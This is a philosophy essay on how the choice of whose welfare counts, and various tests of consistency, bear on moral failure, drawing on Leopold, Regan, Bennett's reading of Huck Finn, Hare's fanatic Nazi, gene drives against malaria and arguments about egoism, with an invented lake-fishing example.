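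Leopold's standard puts the good of the biotic community above that of its individual members, so if too many deer are stripping a hillside, that is a reason to shoot some of them. The American philosopher Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He held that any creature with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of its own future is a "subject of a life" and has a value that nobody may override merely to benefit others. He argued that Leopold's standard might make it right to kill a human being to save a rare wildflower, if the flower contributed more to the biotic community, since human beings are plentiful. He called such views "environmental fascism." 1000-Word Philosophy reports a similar objection, that the view would seem to permit killing a large part of the human population because of the damage people do to the environment.

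J. Baird Callicott, Leopold's best-known philosophical defender, replied that the land ethic adds to older duties and does not replace them. People belong to families, nations and humanity as well as to the land, and duties to the closer communities usually come first. This priority rules out killing people to save flowers. But Leopold's standard mentions only the biotic community, so Callicott needs a separate reason for the priority.

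Regan's own view also has a drawback. He held that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, and that an endangered species has no claim beyond the rights of its individual members. If a few hundred imported goats were eating the last plants of a species on an island, he could not justify shooting the goats to save the plants. Yet he did not think equal value required equal outcomes. If four people and a dog were in a lifeboat that could hold only four of them, he thought the dog should go overboard, because it would lose less by dying than any of the people would. He added that the same would be true if the choice were between one person and a million dogs.

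## How the choice of beneficiary changes what counts as a moral failure

Regan would throw a million dogs overboard to save one person, and many utilitarians would call that a terrible wrong. Since he would have followed his own code faithfully, their complaint would be that the code itself is bad.

### Breaking a code and having a bad one

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses two examples to show how much failing by one's own moral code can differ from acting wrongly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri, where people treated slaves like any other property. As the raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck feels more and more guilty, because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But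 when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to betray his friend, and answers that he is white. Huck thinks he has acted wickedly out of weakness, and he has failed by the standard of his own code, but he has done the right thing.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, lived up to his code. In a speech to SS generals, he said he cared whether other nations starved only so far as Germany needed them as slaves. Bennett argues that Himmler had a morality, though a wicked one, because he spoke of murdering the Jews as a heavy duty he carried out against his own feelings. The speech is weak evidence of what Himmler felt, since it was meant to steady his officers, but the example only requires that a person could commit mass murder conscientiously. Bennett is surely right that "rotten principles may be as difficult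 to keep as decent ones." He calls a morality bad when he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he does not claim he can prove his own to be better.

Himmler's code was bad largely because of the people it left out, but codes can be bad for other reasons. Bennett also discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, who argued that a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad and so deserves infinite punishment. If Edwards was wrong, his main mistake was about what sinners deserve.

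A code can also fail by its own standard even when everyone obeys it. The village's fixed limit for each family would fail this way if the number of families kept growing.

### Four policies for one lake

Suppose the village must choose among four policies for its lake. The invented scores below show how much better or worse off than today each policy would leave those it affects. The fisher owns the village's biggest boat and would gain most from an unrestricted lake. He also has a farm, so he could manage without fishing.

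| Policy | Fisher | Rest of village | People downstream | Lake life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Village quota | 6 | 6 | −4 | −8 |
| Quota shared with downstream towns | 4 | 5 | 5 | −7 |
| Lake closed to fishing | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Adding the scores of everyone who counts gives a total for each goal:

| Policy | Fisher alone | Whole village | All people | All life |
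|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Village quota | 6 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Quota shared with downstream towns | 4 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| Lake closed to fishing | −1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |

Each goal favors a different policy. The fisher does best with no limit (10), the village with its own quota (12), all people together with the shared quota (14), and all life with closure (9).

Suppose the village lets its lake warden decide, and she closes the lake. If her goal should be the welfare of all life, she has done her duty, because closing the lake scores 9, higher than any other policy. If it should be the welfare of all people, she has done wrong, because she gave up 14 points of human welfare and left people no better off in total than if she had set no limit. If it should be the welfare of the village, she has chosen the worst policy available. Her critics and defenders can reach these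 different verdicts while agreeing on all the sums.

The village quota is a less dramatic case but probably a more common one. Compared with having no limit, the fisher loses 4 points and his neighbors gain 10. The villagers might see the quota as a victory of morality over greed and teach their children to admire the fisher for accepting it. The people downstream still lose 4 points, and they might see the quota only as an agreement among the villagers about how to divide what they take from them.

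### Real errors of arithmetic

A villager who counts all life might drop a minus sign when adding up the scores for the village quota. She would get 6 + 6 − 4 + 8 = 16 instead of 0, and prefer the quota to closing the lake. The fisher can point out the mistake even if he cares nothing for herons, and she should welcome the correction because it serves her goal. But he can't show by arithmetic that she was wrong to include the herons.

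Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes fishermen on a large lake who believe that they may ignore trivial effects on other people. Suppose there are 101 of them, and anyone who exceeds a sensible limit catches 50 more fish but reduces the catch of each of the others by one. He thinks that one fish makes no real difference to anybody, but the others lose 100 fish in total so that he can gain 50. If all of them do this, each gains 50 fish and loses 100, and soon they cannot feed their children. Parfit points out that they reach this disaster without doing anything they believe to be wrong.

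Parfit calls the belief that trivial effects don't matter a mistake in moral mathematics. Someone who, like Scanlon, refuses to add up small complaints could reply that this belief is a moral view rather than a miscalculation. But Parfit's argument doesn't depend on adding them up. He says we can instead ask what the fishermen do together, and together they impose a great loss on every one of them. Fishermen who want all their families to eat are therefore wrong by their own standard to ignore small effects. A fisherman who cares only about his own catch makes no such error, because he catches more by exceeding the limit, whatever the others do.

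### What the sums take for granted

The totals treat a point of welfare as equally good whoever receives it. Nobody has an instrument for comparing a heron's welfare with a farmer's, and "lake life" combines herons with the fish they eat. Adding the scores also lets one party's gains offset another's losses, which many philosophers reject. The warden did wrong under three of the goals only if choosing anything less than the best policy is wrong.

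Suppose the villagers judge each policy by whichever party does worst under it, instead of adding up the scores. Each goal still favors the same policy as before, so the disagreement does not arise from the adding. If only the fisher counts, having no limit is best. If the whole village counts, the village quota is best because neither he nor the rest of the village scores below 6. If all people count, the shared quota is best because no group scores below 4. If lake life counts too, closure is best because no party loses more than 1. This test treats each group as a single party, though, so a group's score could hide the ruin of one family.

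Equal weight matters much more. If a point for lake life counts half as much as a point for people, closure scores 4.5 and the shared quota scores 10.5. Closure is the best policy only if a point for lake life counts more than seven-eighths as much as a point for people. Someone can therefore count the fish and herons for their own sakes, as most defenders of animals would ask, and still think closing the lake would be wrong.

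### Eliminating malaria mosquitoes

Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, 95 percent of them in Africa, allAfrica (2026) reports. Mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* group spread *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria. One proposal is to eliminate these mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half. If the modification prevents one sex from developing, it can spread until the mosquitoes can't find enough mates and the population collapses.

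*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines when it could be right to wipe out a species on purpose. Its 19 authors, who include ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, concluded that it might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely." Most of them found the case compelling for the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, sometimes including people. The fly causes great suffering, and its removal from North America is not known to have had substantial environmental effects.

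Kaebnick and colleagues thought the argument for eliminating the mosquitoes was arguably even stronger, because malaria does so much harm to people and another mosquito species would probably fill their ecological role. But they also thought nobody has to make this choice, because ending malaria requires eliminating only the parasite, *Plasmodium*. That might be possible with bed nets, better health care, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying it. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) describes a project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute that aims to modify mosquitoes in this way. Eliminating *Plasmodium* would also be a deliberate extinction, though Kaebnick and colleagues consider it easier to justify.

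If only people's welfare counts for its own sake, sparing mosquitoes matters only so far as it benefits people. *Hybrid mosquitoes?* reports that most participants in focus groups in rural Tanzania wanted to go further than the scientists. They thought mosquito modification should target all mosquitoes, not just those that transmit malaria. Participants said that every kind of mosquito has itchy, painful bites, and they feared that modified mosquitoes could still carry other diseases. Some hoped mosquitoes would disappear from their communities, as jiggers (parasitic fleas) had.

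Other people think this gives too little weight to everything else. One specialist interviewed for *Experts' moral views on gene drive technologies* complained that humans had long been "making a special case for their own interests." Another asked how mosquitoes could be important enough to justify not saving 500,000 lives a year, but also thought there must be ways to respect both.

In the lake case, counting more beings led to more protection for the fish. With mosquitoes and screwworms, the effect is less predictable. Counting the pain of deer and cattle, for example, strengthens the case for eliminating the screwworm. *The ethics of species extinctions* argues more generally that concern for creatures that feel can support arguments for or against an extinction, and so can concern for ecosystems. It also matters whether the beneficiaries are individual insects or species, because someone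 who values only the species could accept the death of a billion mosquitoes as long as enough survived to breed.

If removing only the parasite works as well and as quickly as removing the mosquitoes, people with any of these goals can support it, except those concerned for the parasite itself. Whether it does is a question of fact, and Kaebnick and colleagues accept that Africa may need gene drives that suppress mosquitoes locally and temporarily. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drive that eliminated the mosquitoes would be ready three years before any alternative and would prevent half of all malaria deaths. At 500,000 deaths a year, waiting for the alternative would allow 750,000 preventable deaths. People who count only human welfare would regard the delay as a catastrophic moral failure, while some of those who value species for their own sakes might regard it as a duty.

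The verdicts in the *Science* paper also suggest that people do not always apply their stated goals evenly. Rats and mice threaten many island species with extinction, yet Kaebnick and colleagues know of nobody who would accept more than a negligible risk of wiping out these rodents worldwide. They ask whether people are more willing to eliminate flies and mosquitoes partly because they dislike parasites or consider insects lower forms of life. Many Western conservationists say that all species have equal intrinsic value, but some African philosophers openly rank them, which at least allows critics to examine the reasons for the ranking.

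Kaebnick and colleagues think the people who live where scientists would release the insects should usually have the main say. This view is harder to defend when the releases would cause a species' complete extinction, because people elsewhere also claim a stake in the world's species. The question is becoming practical, as gene-drive research is nearing Africa, according to *Malaria control*, a November 2026 SciDev.Net explainer.

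### Failures that need no wrong goal

Many moral failures have nothing to do with the choice of beneficiaries. The most familiar is weakness of will. A fisherman may believe in the village quota, see a shoal near his boat at dusk, and take a second load anyway. He doesn't need a better code, and he would agree with his neighbors that he did wrong. Stronger willpower would make him a better man, but it would have made Huck Finn betray Jim, because Huck believed he ought to turn in a man who had escaped slavery.

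Bennett thinks Huck could have avoided his dilemma by changing his principles. Huck instead decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest, because he can't imagine any code except the one he learned. Bennett notes that this will turn out well as long as Huck's sympathies are broad and kind, but that people need principles for the days when they feel mean or angry.

Ignorance can make people with a wide goal act like people with a narrow one. Suppose the villagers want to do what is best for all people, but nobody has told them that their fishing affects the towns downstream. They will score every policy's effect on the towns as 0. The village quota then seems to do most for all people, with 12 points against 9 for the shared quota, so they choose the same policy as a village concerned only with itself. An outsider could not tell the two villages apart by their rules. If both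 learned the true figures, only the villagers who cared about everyone would switch to the shared quota. Villagers who deliberately avoided finding out what happened downstream would be harder to excuse.

People can also know all the relevant facts and lack the time to think them through. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, someone with limited resources must decide how finely to divide up the world and how far ahead to look. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties the person distinguishes plus the number of direct links between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead the person follows the consequences of an act. In a simplified version, the cost of thinking is

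α*b* + β*b**H*<sup>*p*</sup>

where α and β are positive and *p* is at least 1. The first part is the cost of keeping the parties and their links in mind, and the second is the cost of working out what happens to them. With a fixed budget, increasing the breadth reduces the greatest possible depth.

Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the lake warden has a budget of 120. If she distinguishes four parties that all affect one another, there are six links, so *b* is 10 and she can look 11 steps ahead. With eight such parties, there are 28 links, so *b* is 36 and she can look only 2 steps ahead. She may then miss a collapse in the fish stock that would have been obvious if she had considered fewer parties.

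Kanwal and colleagues give an example in which considering only the near future reverses a decision. An online platform has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Its managers can punish either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Punishment reduces polarization immediately but causes resentment, which spreads slowly. All the scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

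| How far ahead the managers look | Punish extremists only | Punish extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Managers who look two steps ahead will punish the connector too, because they see the quick benefit and miss the backlash. Kanwal and colleagues call the loss of about 0.32 "moral regret," meaning how much worse the chosen act is than the best one. Managers who look much further ahead will suffer the same loss if they treat the connector and the extremists as one group, since they then have to punish all three or none. They can avoid it by distinguishing three groups (extremists, connector and moderates). In both cases the managers have the right values and make no errors in the calculations they make.

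The example shows that limited attention can cause moral failure by itself, but not how often it does, because Kanwal and colleagues chose the figures to illustrate the point. Their suggestion that utilitarianism, contractualism and other theories are different ways to reduce the thinking a decision requires, each suited to different circumstances, is less convincing. For instance, they represent contractualism as choosing the act whose worst-off party does best, and treat this as a shortcut toward the highest total welfare. But Scanlon thinks total welfare is the wrong standard, and he would still think so if there were enough time to calculate it.

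The model also starts with a fixed list of everyone whose welfare matters. A manager who lumps people together still counts them all, but treats them too crudely. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about welfare itself as well as about how to spend their limited attention. The fisher who wants no limit on his catch may fully understand what that will do to the towns downstream and still want no limit, even with unlimited time to think.

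## Why a consistent code can still be wrong

The fisher who would ruin the towns downstream can be consistent. He thinks each person should serve his own welfare, knows that fishing without limit would serve his, and concludes that he should fish without limit. His neighbors would like to find a mistake in this reasoning, because he would have to admit it whatever he cared about. Philosophers have looked for such mistakes with several tests of consistency, which detect different faults.

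### What tests of consistency can catch

A code's rules may contradict each other about the same act. Suppose the village forbids fishing on feast days but allows every family to fish on the day after a storm. If a storm comes the day before a feast, the rules imply that families both may and may not fish the next day. At least one rule needs an exception, but the contradiction does not show which one. The villagers could remove the contradiction with either a fair exception or a cruel one.

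A dilemma is different. A man who has made two promises and can keep only one will break a rule whatever he does, and some philosophers have thought that a code must be inconsistent if it allows this. Kant held that duties cannot conflict. But getting a contradiction out of the man's situation takes more than the two promises:

1. He ought to keep the first promise.
2. He ought to keep the second promise.
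3. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
4. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
5. Therefore he can keep both promises, which is false.

Someone who thinks that dilemmas are real can reject the third or fourth premise.

In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a consistent moral code can still produce dilemmas. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. She compared moral rules to those of a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a black two meets a red ace, but the cards could fall so that this never happens. Likewise, the rule about promises is consistent even if a man's promises clash, because they might not have clashed.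 Marcus thought he could properly feel guilty about the promise he broke, and that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make such clashes rarer.

Her test rules out very few codes. Rules that tell every family to both fish and rest on Sundays fail it, since no family could do both. But a rule that every family must land more fish than any of its neighbors passes, because a lake could have only one family on it. A code that tells the villagers to enslave all newcomers also passes easily.

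A stricter test requires that similar cases be judged alike, which is what R. M. Hare meant by universalizability. This test exposes special pleading. If the fisher claims that he alone may ignore the quota, he has to point to some difference between himself and his neighbors other than the fact that he is himself.

The same test can expose a problem in a code that favors one nation. Himmler cared about other peoples only as far as Germany needed them, but "Germany" is a proper name, and a principle that covers all like cases cannot contain a proper name. He could replace it with a description such as "the superior race," but then he would need evidence that the Germans fit it. Or he could say that everyone should serve their own nation, which implies that Poles ought to resist the Germans.

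A universal principle can still be very specific. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, reports Hare's view that a ban on killing with exceptions for self-defense and adultery is just as universal as a ban with no exceptions. The founding families can therefore pass the test by saying that those who settle a lake first may keep others out. This commits them to staying away from any lake that other people settled first, but they give up nothing by accepting that if they don't want to fish elsewhere.

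### Hare's Nazi

Hare hoped to get more from this test by combining it with imagination, as in his example of the creditor who must picture himself in a debtor's prison. The hardest case for him was a sincere Nazi, and Hare (1963), in *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, examined how far a liberal could argue with one. The argument goes like this:

1. The Nazi judges that people ought to kill all Jews.
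2. By the test of like cases, he must also judge that people ought to kill him if he turns out to be a Jew.
3. Because a moral judgment is also an instruction, he must be willing to say, "If I am a Jew, kill me."
4. He imagines that situation in detail, including how afraid he would be and how much he would want to live.
5. If he now finds that he cannot give the instruction, he must withdraw his original judgment.

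Hare imagined someone showing a Nazi apparently solid proof that his and his wife's real parents were Jews. He expected that hardly any Nazi would then ask to be sent to Buchenwald with his family, but he admitted that a Nazi could do so without contradicting himself.

Hare called a man who would do this a fanatic. Such a man puts an ideal of how people or the world should be above everyone's interests, including his own. The argument relies on a person's unwillingness to accept a judgment that would harm his own interests, so it fails against someone willing to sacrifice them. Hare conceded this, but took comfort in his belief that true fanatics are rare and that most of their followers are thoughtless or misinformed. If he was right, the argument could change many minds, but it would still not refute the most dedicated murderers, perhaps only because of their dedication.

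### Taking on other people's wishes

In *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare tried to make it harder for a fanatic to be consistent. He now argued that people cannot fully know what it is like to be in someone else's position, with that person's wishes, unless they form equally strong wishes about what should happen if they were in it.

Gale describes Hare's example of a driver who can park only by moving another man's bicycle, which its owner would prefer to leave where it is. Suppose the driver's wish to park has a strength of 6 and the owner's wish a strength of 2. By imagining himself as the owner, the driver acquires a wish of strength 2 that the bicycle should stay put if he were in that position. He now has two conflicting wishes of his own, and the wish to park is stronger, so he ought to move the bicycle. If the owner's wish had a strength of 7, the driver ought to leave the bicycle alone.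 Hare concluded that everyone who thinks morally in this way will favor whatever best satisfies the wishes of all those affected, which is a form of utilitarianism.

The Nazi would have to take on his victims' wishes too. If his wish to kill has a strength of 1,000, and 10,000 victims each want to live with a strength of 100, their wishes outweigh his by 1,000,000 to 1,000. A fanatic could now keep his view only if his ideal outweighed everything his victims wanted, and Hare thought no real person's ideal would.

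The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) objects that what I would want in some situation differs from what I now want for that situation. Its author imagines becoming a racist. He would then want to live by his racist wishes, but he now wants wider experience to change his mind if that ever happens. Similarly, a man who is trying to stop drinking may ask his wife to hide the whisky on Saturday night, however much he begs for it, because he can imagine the craving perfectly well.

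The fanatic can reason in the same way. He can admit that if he were a Jew, he would desperately want to live, and still prescribe that people should ignore that wish, in his own case as in any other. He has imagined the victim's position and judged all similar cases the same way.

The post adds that Hare knew the difference between the two kinds of wish but thought vivid imagination would lead from one to the other. This is plausible for pain. If someone says he knows exactly how a burn will feel and doesn't mind at all, he probably doesn't know. But the examples of the racist and the drinker show that it isn't true of all wishes. A Nazi who really imagined his victims' suffering might acquire some aversion to it, but that aversion might be weaker than theirs, or too weak to outweigh his ideal.

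Peter Singer pointed out that under Hare's theory, the fanatic can't justifiably call his ideal truer than his victims' wishes, because the theory denies that moral judgments report facts. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* replies that if no wish needs to be backed by facts, the fanatic's doesn't either, and he can simply want certain other wishes to go unsatisfied.

Gale finds a gap even earlier in the argument. Universalizability requires people to judge like cases alike, which means only that they must use the same weights each time. Hare thought it also required them to give everyone's wishes equal weight. Suppose a villager always gives fishermen's wishes twice the weight of farmers' wishes. If a fisherman's wish has a strength of 4 and a farmer's has 6, he will side with the fisherman, 8 to 6. He can apply this rule everywhere and say that it would apply to him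 if he took up farming. Hare could answer that a villager who fully imagined being the farmer would feel the farmer's wish at its full strength, but that answer relies on the same doubtful claim about imagination.

Even if Hare could show that equally strong wishes deserve equal weight, weighing them this way would not always protect the victims. A commenter on the 2008 post asked whether a racist majority's wishes might outweigh those of a small minority. Suppose a million people each want, with a strength of 1, to expel 5,000 others, who each want to stay with a strength of 100. The majority's wishes outweigh the minority's by 1,000,000 to 500,000.

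### Criticizing fanatics without refuting them

Fanatics can reason well about everything except their ideal. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) illustrates this with a nineteenth-century medical case. Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts, came to believe that God required him to kill his young daughter. After killing her, he announced that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he calmly explained that the word "day" in scripture has no definite length. Katsafanas calls this explanation quite clever, since many readers of the Bible agree that the word is ambiguous.

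Freeman held false beliefs about what God would do, so he is a less pure case than Hare's Nazi, who could have all his facts right. But Katsafanas thinks we can criticize fanatics without showing that their values are false or incoherent. In his account, a fanatic treats certain values as beyond question because his sense of himself depends on them. He feels threatened when other people do not share them, and he identifies with a group that does. Holding values in this way tends to harm the fanatic and the people around him.

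Calling someone a fanatic is a criticism of how they hold an ideal, so it doesn't apply to a relaxed and tolerant believer in the same ideal. People also often use the word to insult reformers. Defenders of slavery used it for abolitionists, and William Wilberforce answered that if feeling for the sufferings of others made him a fanatic, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large."

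### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Wilberforce's reply suggests that feeling can reveal errors that reasoning does not. Bennett compares Huck Finn, Heinrich Himmler and Jonathan Edwards because all three held a bad morality but differed in how much sympathy they felt. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow feeling.

Huck's sympathy overrides his principles. Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck considers favor turning Jim in. They include Miss Watson's claim to Jim and Jim's plan to steal his own children from a man Huck doesn't know. When Jim calls Huck his only friend, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, but he doesn't treat Jim's words as an argument.

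On Bennett's reading, Himmler also felt some sympathy but acted on his principles instead. He wanted his men to kill without becoming "heartless ruffians" or having nervous breakdowns. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division within him.

Edwards seems to have felt little conflict. He wrote that the saints in heaven will rejoice as they watch the torments of the damned and will feel no pity for them, since God feels none. Bennett judges Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's because Edwards approved of endless agony, though he tormented nobody himself.

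Bennett advises testing principles against sympathy and revising them if the conflict becomes intolerable. He thinks something like this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. Owen wrote that anyone who had watched a man choke on poison gas would stop telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

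However, Bennett does not think that people should always act on their sympathies. He thinks a mother should let the doctor examine her sick child even if the child clings to her and screams. He also thinks that it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things in that war should not have become a pacifist because of them. He offers no rule for distinguishing this soldier's case from Owen's. People also cannot list which of their own principles are bad, because nobody can coherently accept a principle and call it bad, any more than they can believe something and call it false. They can only suspect that some of their principles are mistaken and stay open to correction.

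Sympathy can make a person doubt a premise that everyone around him accepts, which the tests of consistency cannot do. But it is strongest toward people we know. Huck had spent days on a raft with Jim, while a villager who has never met anyone from the towns downstream may feel nothing when their fish disappear. People can also learn not to feel pity, as Edwards thought the saints would.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support Bennett's lesson, especially given the final part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate escape game, which keeps Jim locked up for weeks. Bennett's point that a person's feelings can be better than his principles does not depend on the novel, but Huck's part in the game is a good reason not to treat his sympathies as a reliable guide.

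### Does consistency favor good aims?

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that consistency itself would push people toward better aims. In a 1958 debate with the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he said he believed coherence had more affinity with goodness than with evil. He thought that when people have to explain and justify their decisions, doing so usually pulls those decisions toward goodness.

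Fuller developed the idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He listed eight things lawmakers must do to make law at all. Their rules should be general, public, clear and reasonably stable, and should apply to future conduct. They should not contradict one another or demand the impossible, and officials should enforce them as announced. Fuller called these requirements the inner morality of law.

Hart replied in a 1965 review that poisoning is also a purposive activity and has internal principles. A competent poisoner will avoid even a deadly poison if it makes the victim vomit, because the victim may survive, but nobody would call this principle the morality of poisoning. Hart thought Fuller had confused pursuing a purpose efficiently with having a good purpose.

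Fuller could accept that a consistent tyranny is possible and still doubt that many had existed. He challenged Hart to find regimes that had combined real respect for legality with brutal indifference to justice. The Nazis used secret and retroactive laws, and Himmler told his generals that the murder of the Jews was a glorious page of history that nobody would ever write. This is some evidence for Fuller, because it suggests that certain aims cannot be achieved if they are announced. But secrecy is useful only if other people would object, so the obstacle Himmler faced was their values rather than logic.

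American slavery is better evidence for Hart. Southern states published their slave codes and courts applied them for generations, while boys like Huck learned to think of helping a runaway as theft. Edwards's case also suggests that trying to justify a belief can lead someone in the wrong direction. His argument that sinners deserve infinite punishment made his belief in hell more systematic but no kinder. Fuller's claim is most plausible where rulers must justify themselves to the people they harm, and under many of the worst codes rulers have not had to do so.

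### Does egoism contradict itself?

If egoism were self-contradictory, even the fisher would have to give it up. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) made the best-known attempt to prove that it is. He asked what people can mean by "my own good," and argued that a pleasure can belong to me but its goodness cannot. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then it is simply good, and everyone has as much reason to promote it as I do. An egoist who says he should aim only at his own happiness must therefore mean that it is the only good thing in the world. But the same applies to everyone else's happiness under egoism, so egoism implies that many different things are "each of them the only good thing there is."

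The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives several replies to Moore's argument. Egoists can avoid the phrase "my own good" and say that each person ought to pursue their own happiness. C. D. Broad suggested that an egoist could agree that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, and add that each person should be concerned only with their own. Or an egoist could say that "good for me" is a separate idea from "good" and gives reasons only to me. Moore thought that adding "for me" to "good" only caused confusion, but his argument assumes that whatever is good gives everyone a reason to promote it, which an egoist denies.

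Henry Sidgwick thought it reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and also reasonable to pursue everyone's, and he worried that only God could guarantee that the two would never conflict. Moore mocked this, because not even God can remove a contradiction by changing the facts. His objection holds against claims that each of two things is the only good. But if Sidgwick's principles are rules of conduct, the facts do matter. In a world where God always rewarded people for promoting the general happiness, they could obey both rules, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's test. Egoism also passes her test, because people's interests might never conflict.

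Kurt Baier's argument in *The Moral Point of View* (1958) concerns a world in which they do. He imagined two candidates for a presidency, B and K, each of whom would benefit from killing the other:

1. Killing K is in B's interest, so according to egoism B ought to do it.
2. Stopping B is in K's interest, so according to egoism K ought to do that.
3. It is wrong to prevent people from doing what they ought to do.
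4. Therefore it is wrong for K to stop B, and also not wrong.

An egoist can reject the third premise, which is not part of egoism. Similarly, a chess player can see which move an opponent ought to make and try to prevent it. Baier also objected that egoism provides no way to settle conflicts of interest. *An Investigation Of The Forms And Defenses Of Teleological Ethical Theories* (Pederson, 1970) reports John Hospers's answer that a person who holds egoism only as a view about what he himself should do can settle the conflicts he is involved in, and does not need to settle anyone else's. Whether this answer is good enough depends on what morality is for. Baier thought that morality should serve the good of everyone alike, and the egoist does not share this goal.

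Brian Medlin (1957) based his argument on the view that ultimate moral principles express the speaker's attitudes and aim to produce similar attitudes in others. Hauptli explains in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (2013) that, on this view, an egoist who addresses Tom, Dick and Harry must want each of them to come out on top and also not care about any of them. Medlin called this inconsistent, but not a contradiction, because attitudes are not statements. He thought that it could not guide anyone.

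Hospers replied that the egoist need only hope that each person tries to win. The egoist might enjoy a dangerous world where everyone competes and nobody asks for help, much as spectators can want every player to try to win without caring who does.

Medlin also pointed out that preaching egoism is usually bad for an egoist, since his converts will look after themselves at his expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a view may not qualify as a morality if its holders cannot openly recommend it, but that this does not make the view inconsistent.

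Medlin's main argument has since become a problem for his own theory of language. Ayars and Rosen (2021), in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, restate it with a race that both Tom and Harry would benefit from winning. An egoist must say that Tom should win and that Harry should win. If "should" expresses a preference about the outcome, the egoist prefers each man's victory to the other's, which makes no sense. James Dreier suggested that accepting egoism means preferring the property of doing what is best for oneself. Runners in a race share a preference in this sense, because each wants to win. When the egoist says that Tom should win, he expresses his preference for that property and the belief that Tom can have it only by winning. He can say the same of Harry.

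Ayars and Rosen think that Dreier's solution fails for other views that refer to the person who holds them. For example, Dreier describes an egomaniac named Alan, who thinks that everyone should serve him, as preferring that Alan be happy. But if amnesia makes Alan forget his own name, he can still think that everyone should serve him without having any preference about "Alan." Ayars and Rosen conclude that either this theory of moral language is wrong or there is something odd about egoism after all. The question is not completely settled, but an egoist who believes that moral judgments state facts can ignore this version of it.

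If these arguments refuted egoism, they would also refute ordinary family duties. Most people think that a mother should put her own child first. Suppose two mothers each want the last place in a lifeboat for their child. Each ought to try to get it, each will prevent the other from doing what she ought to do, and an onlooker who approves of both cannot want both to succeed. Egoism has the same structure as every other code that gives different people different aims, but unlike most of them, it gives each person only one aim, their own welfare.

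Critics who accept that egoism is consistent can still ask why each person should favor themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a principle of favoring people with blue eyes, which would seem arbitrary without some further reason. An egoist can answer that "it will make me better off" seems to need no further reason, while "they have blue eyes" does. A. C. Ewing objected more simply that egoists recognize only one kind of reason. When a child is drowning, they must deny that this fact by itself gives them any reason to help. That denial doesn't contradict egoism, but most people find it incredible.

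## Whether a final goal can be mistaken

An egoist who thinks he has no reason to help a drowning child may have reasoned correctly from his goal. Most people would say the goal itself is mistaken, but philosophers have long doubted whether reasoning can correct a final goal.

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal, or a statesman whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and looks for the best way to reach it.

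Aristotle believed that people could have bad ends. He thought everyone wishes for what appears good to them, but only a good person sees what really is good, much as only a healthy body shows which foods are wholesome. He said people pardon someone who accidentally kills a man with a drink meant to save him, but blame someone who doesn't know what he ought to aim at. The comparison with health has a weakness, though, because doctors can recognize a sick body without knowing which foods are wholesome, while it is hard to recognize a good person without already knowing which ends are good.

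Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he does it for his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Hume concluded that reason can never account for ultimate ends. He contrasted Oedipus, who made a mistake of fact when he killed his father without recognizing him, with the emperor Nero, who knew all the facts when he killed his mother. People detest Nero because they feel a sentiment to which he had become hardened, not because they noticed a fact that he missed.

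*Hume's Ethics* (2023) points out that Hume gave reason a major role in determining moral principles, since only reason can show which conduct benefits society. But in his view, reason cannot make someone care whether society benefits.

People who call a final goal like Nero's mistaken could mean that it rests on a false belief, that pursuing it prevents him from achieving it, that it conflicts with his other convictions, that it is arbitrary, or that it is false whatever anyone thinks.

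### False beliefs

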